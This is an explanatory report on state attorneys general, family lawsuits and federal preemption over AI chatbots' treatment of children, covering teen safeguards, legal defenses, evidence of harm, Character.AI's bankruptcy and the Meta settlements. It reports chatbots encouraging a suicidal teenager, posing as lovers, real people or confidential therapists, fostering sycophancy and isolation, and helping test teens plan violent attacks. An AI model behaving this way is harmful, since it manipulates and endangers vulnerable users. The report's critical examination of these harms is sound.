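OpenAI says it wants to "treat teens like teens". Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said in ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) that the purpose was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls". The rule against implied feelings comes close to what the attorneys general asked for in December, though they wanted it for adults too. OpenAI has also begun to publish results on how its models handle difficult cases involving users under 18. This partly meets the demand for published safety tests, but the company designs and runs the tests itself.

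OpenAI repeated much of this in October, when eight states sued it. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are a fair response to the claim that teenagers mostly use ChatGPT as a companion, but they have little bearing on the cases in the lawsuits. A small group could talk to it for hours without raising the average above 15 minutes, and a student who uses it for homework may also confide in it.

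Some other recipients of the letter, such as Replika, rely on an adults-only rule. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18, and in December 2025 it said it was developing software to detect younger users. It also published measurements of sycophancy in its models, a problem the attorneys general had raised that month with all 12 companies.

### The limits of age checks

Almost all of these measures depend on knowing who is a child. Civil liberties groups worry that adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers may have to submit a selfie or an identity document to use the full product. A law requiring age checks would extend this to everyone. In late 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors because it would make chatbot companies check every user's age. People ask chatbots about their health,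 sexuality and debts, and many would not do so if the company had a copy of their passport. Free speech groups also objected in June 2026, when the White House included federal age verification in an offer to Congress (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*).

Robert Mahari raises the opposite objection, that age checks leave vulnerable adults unprotected. In his comments for Tech Policy Press, he also doubts that a one-line notice that the companion is not real will help much, because the chatbot can contradict it. He would instead look at how long people spend with a companion and step in when use becomes unhealthy. He tentatively suggests that a neutral third party could train users before they unlock a chatbot's romantic features.

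Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76, would have passed any age check. Meta's chatbot told him it had feelings. OpenAI designed ChatGPT for Teens to avoid such claims and to identify itself consistently as AI, but the company provides it only to users under 18.

### Speech, Section 230 and causation

The companies have relied on several defenses in court, developed mainly in suits by bereaved families. Character Technologies made the free speech argument in January 2025, in response to a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. It argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech as well as the speaker's right to produce it, so it does not matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own. The company compared the case with earlier suits that blamed songs, films and games for suicides and violence. Courts had generally dismissed those suits.

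The comparison has some merit. If juries can award damages for a dark conversation with a fictional character, publishers could also become nervous about dark novels. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that California could not ban the sale of violent video games to minors. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, can answer a user, remember what he said the day before, and ask him to come home. Some of the families' complaints are also about things other than what the chatbots said, such as the lack of an age check.

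Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", so Facebook is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. Whether the law covers chatbots depends on who provides their words. A company can argue that users supply the prompts and other people wrote the training text, so the output resembles a search engine's summary of other people's pages. But the law defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a chatbot composes new sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not protect generative AI.

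Character Technologies did not rely on this defense in its first motion against Garcia, but OpenAI raised it against the Raines in November 2025. The defense might fit best where users write the personas, as they do on Character.AI, though even there the company's model generates the replies.

OpenAI's main argument against the Raines was about causation. It said that Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. The causation argument is serious, because suicide rarely has a single cause. Mahari, who has no stake in the case, also expects liability to be hard to establish, since the harm often follows from something the user later does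 in the real world. He concludes that lawmakers should require responsible design rather than count on lawsuits. The terms of use are a weaker defense, because a company can hardly rely on rules if it expects teenagers to ignore them and does not check whether they do.

These defenses are weaker against the states than against the families. The states' deception claims concern OpenAI's own public statements about ChatGPT. Section 230 covers only information from others, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A deception claim also does not require proof that ChatGPT caused a death. The defenses matter more against the negligence and product-defect claims that Florida and Arkansas added.

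### The case for one rulebook

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also responded to the eight suits by saying the company wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position is self-interested but reasonable, because a court order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and a teenager who dislikes the new limits could switch to a rival without them. In August 2026, soon after an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over social media and children, Meta likewise urged its competitors to adopt safety measures similar to those the settlement applied only to Meta.

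OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards for AI in general instead of 50 sets of state rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. The argument is that a company offers much the same chatbot in every state, so if states define a companion chatbot differently or require different age checks, it must either build many versions or apply the strictest rule everywhere. Applying the strictest rule everywhere in effect lets one state's legislature govern the other 49. Compliance also costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google. Supporters add that the burden would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

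State legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The argument for one national rule is much stronger against these laws than against the consumer-protection laws on which most of the states' claims rest. Most of those consumer-protection laws follow the same federal model, and companies that sell nationally have operated under all of them for decades.

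President Donald Trump took the companies' side, writing on 8 December 2025, "There must be only One Rulebook." The Senate had voted 99–1 that summer against a ban on state AI laws, but in November Trump asked Congress to put a new ban into the annual defense bill.

The attorneys general replied on 25 November, two weeks before their letter on sycophantic and delusional outputs. NAAG sent congressional leaders a letter from the attorneys general of 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The 36 signatories listed problems that states had already addressed by law, including sexual deepfakes, rent-setting by algorithm and undisclosed AI in conversations with consumers. They argued that a broad ban would stop states from responding quickly to new dangers, and said they would work with Congress on actual rules. Their best point was that Congress had no national standard to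 offer, so a ban would have removed state rules without replacing them.

All four attorneys general who led the August letter signed this one. Of the nine states that later sued OpenAI, only Arizona, Idaho and Kansas signed it. The other six did not necessarily favor preemption. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, for example, called the earlier proposal for a ten-year ban "an AI amnesty".

### Preemption at the end of 2026

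Congress did not pass the ban, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order. He directed the US attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also asked for a draft federal law that would not override state laws on child safety. That exception covers only the draft, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

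An executive order cannot override state law by itself. Overriding state law takes a federal statute, a regulation authorized by one, or a court ruling that the state law violates the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the federal actions up to late November 2026, none of which was a statute. In March, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and xAI had sued over the Colorado act, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled.

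Congress has also been working on children's safety but has not yet reached agreement. The House passed a package of bills in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", and a Senate committee later advanced its own proposals, which cover chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In November, 45 attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Jeter, *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online*, 2026).

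The leading bill on preemption is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they had proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and protections for minors, so the consumer-protection suits against OpenAI could continue and most state laws about children and chatbots could remain in force.

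The bill would have more effect on what the attorneys general asked for in December. Published safety tests, independent audits and a public log of incidents all fall within the three areas, so the bill might preempt a state law that required them for all users. Trahan's revised plan of 19 November would avoid this by letting state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes her version the more likely starting point. Neither version addresses whether a judge could order audits or incident reports as a remedy in a consumer-protection suit, and OpenAI would have good reason to argue that such an order amounts to a new obligation imposed through the courts.

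## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

No jury is known to have decided whether a chatbot caused a child's death, so the attorneys general and the companies are arguing from complaints, a few preliminary rulings and a small body of research. They disagree about whether chatbots harmed the teenagers in the lawsuits, whether existing law applies, what the companies knew, and how much difference the new safeguards have made.

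### Did chatbots cause the harm?

Most of the public evidence comes from three lawsuits by families. It consists of allegations, supported by chat excerpts that the families' lawyers selected.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. According to her complaint, as summarized in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, his mental health declined severely soon afterwards. He died in February 2024. Garcia alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character presented itself as a real person and as his lover. In one exchange it asked whether he had a plan to kill himself and, when he expressed doubts, told him they were no reason not to go through with it. Shortly before his death it urged him to come home. In other published messages the bot told him not to hurt himself. Character Technologies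 relied mainly on the First Amendment and did not deny that the chats took place. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the company had withheld her son's last messages from her as trade secrets.

In the Texas suit, the parents of two children, aged 17 and 11, accused Character.AI of encouraging self-harm and violence and exposing the children to sexual content, according to National Law Review's *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance*. When the 17-year-old, who is autistic, complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time, it replied that it was not surprised to read about children killing their parents after years of abuse. The reply expressed sympathy with such killings but did not instruct him to kill, and he killed nobody. His mother, who testified to the Senate as Jane Doe (2025), said the company had insisted on private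 arbitration and argued that its terms of use limited its liability to $100.

Adam Raine's parents have the fullest record, because they found months of conversations on his phone. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a farewell note. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively and points to his earlier suicidal thoughts and the chatbot's many suggestions that he seek help. Both descriptions of the logs could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly suggest seeking help and still keep a boy talking about death for months.

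Only the Raines' case is still open. Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in January 2026, and the same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. The Texas suit described above was apparently one of them. The terms are not public, and a settlement does not show whether the chatbots caused the harm. A California judge combined the Raines' case with 12 others for joint handling, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, filed three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

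Research has not settled whether chatbots contribute to suicide either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of these people would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, so a death that follows a conversation does not show that the conversation caused it. But across so many people, even a small harmful effect could cause many deaths.

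The largest experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also included no minors and no group that went without a chatbot.

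Some clinical evidence links chatbot use to worsening delusions. In early 2026, Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard reported that they had searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, most often worsened delusions. The search probably missed cases because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, and a note that mentions a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot made the patient worse. Together with the experiments on sycophancy, the records make it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen an existing delusion. The evidence that chatbots cause suicides is weaker and still depends on individual cases.

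To measure the effect on teenagers in general, researchers would need chat logs linked to health records, with dates that show whether heavy use came before a decline in health. Only the companies have the logs. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 could serve as a natural experiment if someone with access to its records followed the teenagers who lost their companions.

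A court needs less than that. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which allows for other causes. The Raines could win even though their son was already suicidal, if a jury read the whole log and concluded that ChatGPT contributed substantially to his death.

### Does existing law reach chatbot output?

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's suit. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the law would then allow the claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what the chatbot had done to Setzer.

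She held that Character.AI is a product under liability law when a claim concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged role in developing the technology. Futurism reports that the one notable claim she dismissed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

On free speech, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. So the company could raise the argument again later with evidence.

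Critics found this unsatisfactory. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman wondered what First Amendment role the defendants had if they did not claim to be the publishers. FIRE, a free speech group, called Conway's analysis cursory and supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The group has a point, because people use chatbots to obtain and express ideas, and a government that could freely punish chatbot output could also suppress political answers.

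The harder problem is Conway's distinction between the app's design and its expression. A missing age check is clearly design and a story's plot is clearly expression, but a tendency to agree with a suicidal user is both, because the company trains it into the model and users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. Conway did not have to decide which category it falls into, and the case settled before an appeals court could review her order. Other courts are free to disagree with her order.

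Later rulings in the ChatGPT cases have been procedural or temporary. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI because the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the same month a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for about three weeks. His former girlfriend had alleged that ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her. The order shows that a court can act quickly against a specific danger, but it does not decide whether OpenAI is liable for what ChatGPT wrote.

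The states have better precedents for their consumer-protection claims, although these come from social media. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that in June 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, rejected Meta's attempt to defeat the states' claims about Facebook and Instagram before trial. She found that the disputed evidence on deception and harmful design needed a trial. A company could still argue that its chatbot differs from social media because it produces the words itself. An appeals court would have to rule on a chatbot case to set a precedent on product liability and speech, and the coordinated California suits could give one that opportunity.

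### Did companies act "knowingly"?

The attorneys general threatened companies that "knowingly" harm children. An internal policy such as Meta's standards is the most direct evidence of what a company knowingly allowed, but it cannot prove that a particular child had a conversation of the kind the policy allowed.

Chat logs can prove what a chatbot told a child, but not whether anyone at the company knew about it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company was able to detect the danger. A jury might still have to decide whether a company "knows" something that its software recorded but no employee read. That distinction would matter much less under a law like Florida's, where the test is what the company should have known. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts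 Tuesday*, Character Technologies kept internal risk scores for users it had flagged. Those scores could also become evidence that a company was able to detect danger.

Earlier complaints mainly establish when a company was warned. Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 and the Texas families sued in December, so from then on the company could not claim that it had received no warning. The suits do not show what it knew in February 2024, when Setzer died. A warning also counts for more when it describes the recipient's own product. Apple, for example, could learn very little about its own software from the Character.AI examples in the December 2025 letter.

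It can be easier to prove that a company knew children were using its product. About 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts belonged to users who had registered as minors, so the company had a record of them. The Kentucky attorney general's enforcement suit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, also names the company's two founders. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states later cited Kentucky's complaint in a filing in the company's bankruptcy, where they accused the company of marketing Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". No court has ruled on that accusation. The best evidence for testing it would be internal messages about specific risks and testimony from the people who received them.

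A jury has considered a similar question in a case mainly about social media. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in March 2026 jurors in Santa Fe found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer-protection law. They set penalties of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, which state law allows only for willful conduct. The verdict shows that jurors can find that a large company acted willfully in its treatment of children, but it does not show what Meta knew about its chatbots.

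### Have the warnings changed what chatbots do?

The companies changed many settings after August 2025, but only tests can show whether children now get different replies. Earlier results were poor. October slides from WaTech (2025), Washington State's technology agency, cite Common Sense Media tests in which a chatbot responded to a suicide prompt from a teenage test account by asking, "Do you want to do it together?"

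In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab published an assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where available. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls and Meta had announced its interim limits. The chatbots usually responded appropriately to a single, explicit message about suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations that resembled a teenager's real use, they missed signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis. This is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The testers concluded that teenagers should not use the chatbots for mental health support.

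The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in March 2026. Testers posing as teenagers talked about violent attacks and asked for practical help, which eight of the ten chatbots usually gave. Several companies said they had since improved their models. The test covered violence rather than the romantic conversations described in the August letter, so it cannot show whether those conversations have stopped. It does show that a filter for one topic may do little about another.

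Neither test covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. To find out whether warnings work, outsiders would have to test the same products with the same long conversations before and after each change, and companies would have to publish how often failures occur in real use.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies made the largest change to its service for minors, and a year later it was for sale. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Two days later the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with the court.

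The 40 attorneys general used the notice to name the safety and privacy problems they wanted any sale to address. They did not sue or object to a sale, but they reserved the right to object later. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they also pointed out that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. The possibility of reversal is the main weakness of any safeguard a company adopts without a court order.

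The states also raised concerns about the privacy of the chats. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that their notice quoted a Character.AI bot that posed as a therapist during a consumer group's test: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company was by then offering users' conversations to bidders.

The notice had little immediate effect. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that a draft sale contract in November left out all nine conditions the states had set. Later that month, 42 attorneys general formally objected to the proposed sale. They argued that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats written by minors, and that the platform cannot be sold without the safeguards it requires. They asked the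 court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed in November, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney would pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This meets part of the states' request, and the timing suggests that their objection helped. But the exclusion might miss children who registered as adults, and the announcement does not explain what happens to chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16. The judge had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

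Bankruptcy also limits what the company can pay. It generally pauses private lawsuits. A state can continue an enforcement suit but must seek any money alongside other creditors. The two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, before debts and costs.

### New Mexico's awards and the Meta settlements

The largest sums involve Meta and mainly concern Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and added $567 million to the New Mexico jury's penalties, bringing the state's awards to about $942 million.

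Later that month Meta settled with 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The total of about $18 billion is a maximum, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

| Part of the settlements | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
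| Guaranteed | About $12.7 billion over ten years | The main agreement still needed court approval when the states announced it |
| Conditional | About $5 billion | Snap, TikTok and YouTube must adopt similar measures, and the larger platforms must agree to comparable payments |

The published terms of the main settlement include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram, overnight blocks, age checks and an independent auditor. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists no term about AI chatbots. The time limit may indirectly reduce teenagers' use of chatbots inside the two apps, though they can also reach Meta AI through WhatsApp. A ban on misleading statements about safety features might also cover claims about Meta AI.

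New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that his state had secured "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" in court, and that he had hoped the national settlement would include one. The ban addresses the August letter's central complaint with an enforceable order, but it applies to only one company in one state. Torrez was also drafting state legislation to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots, which suggests that even he does not think existing law is enough.
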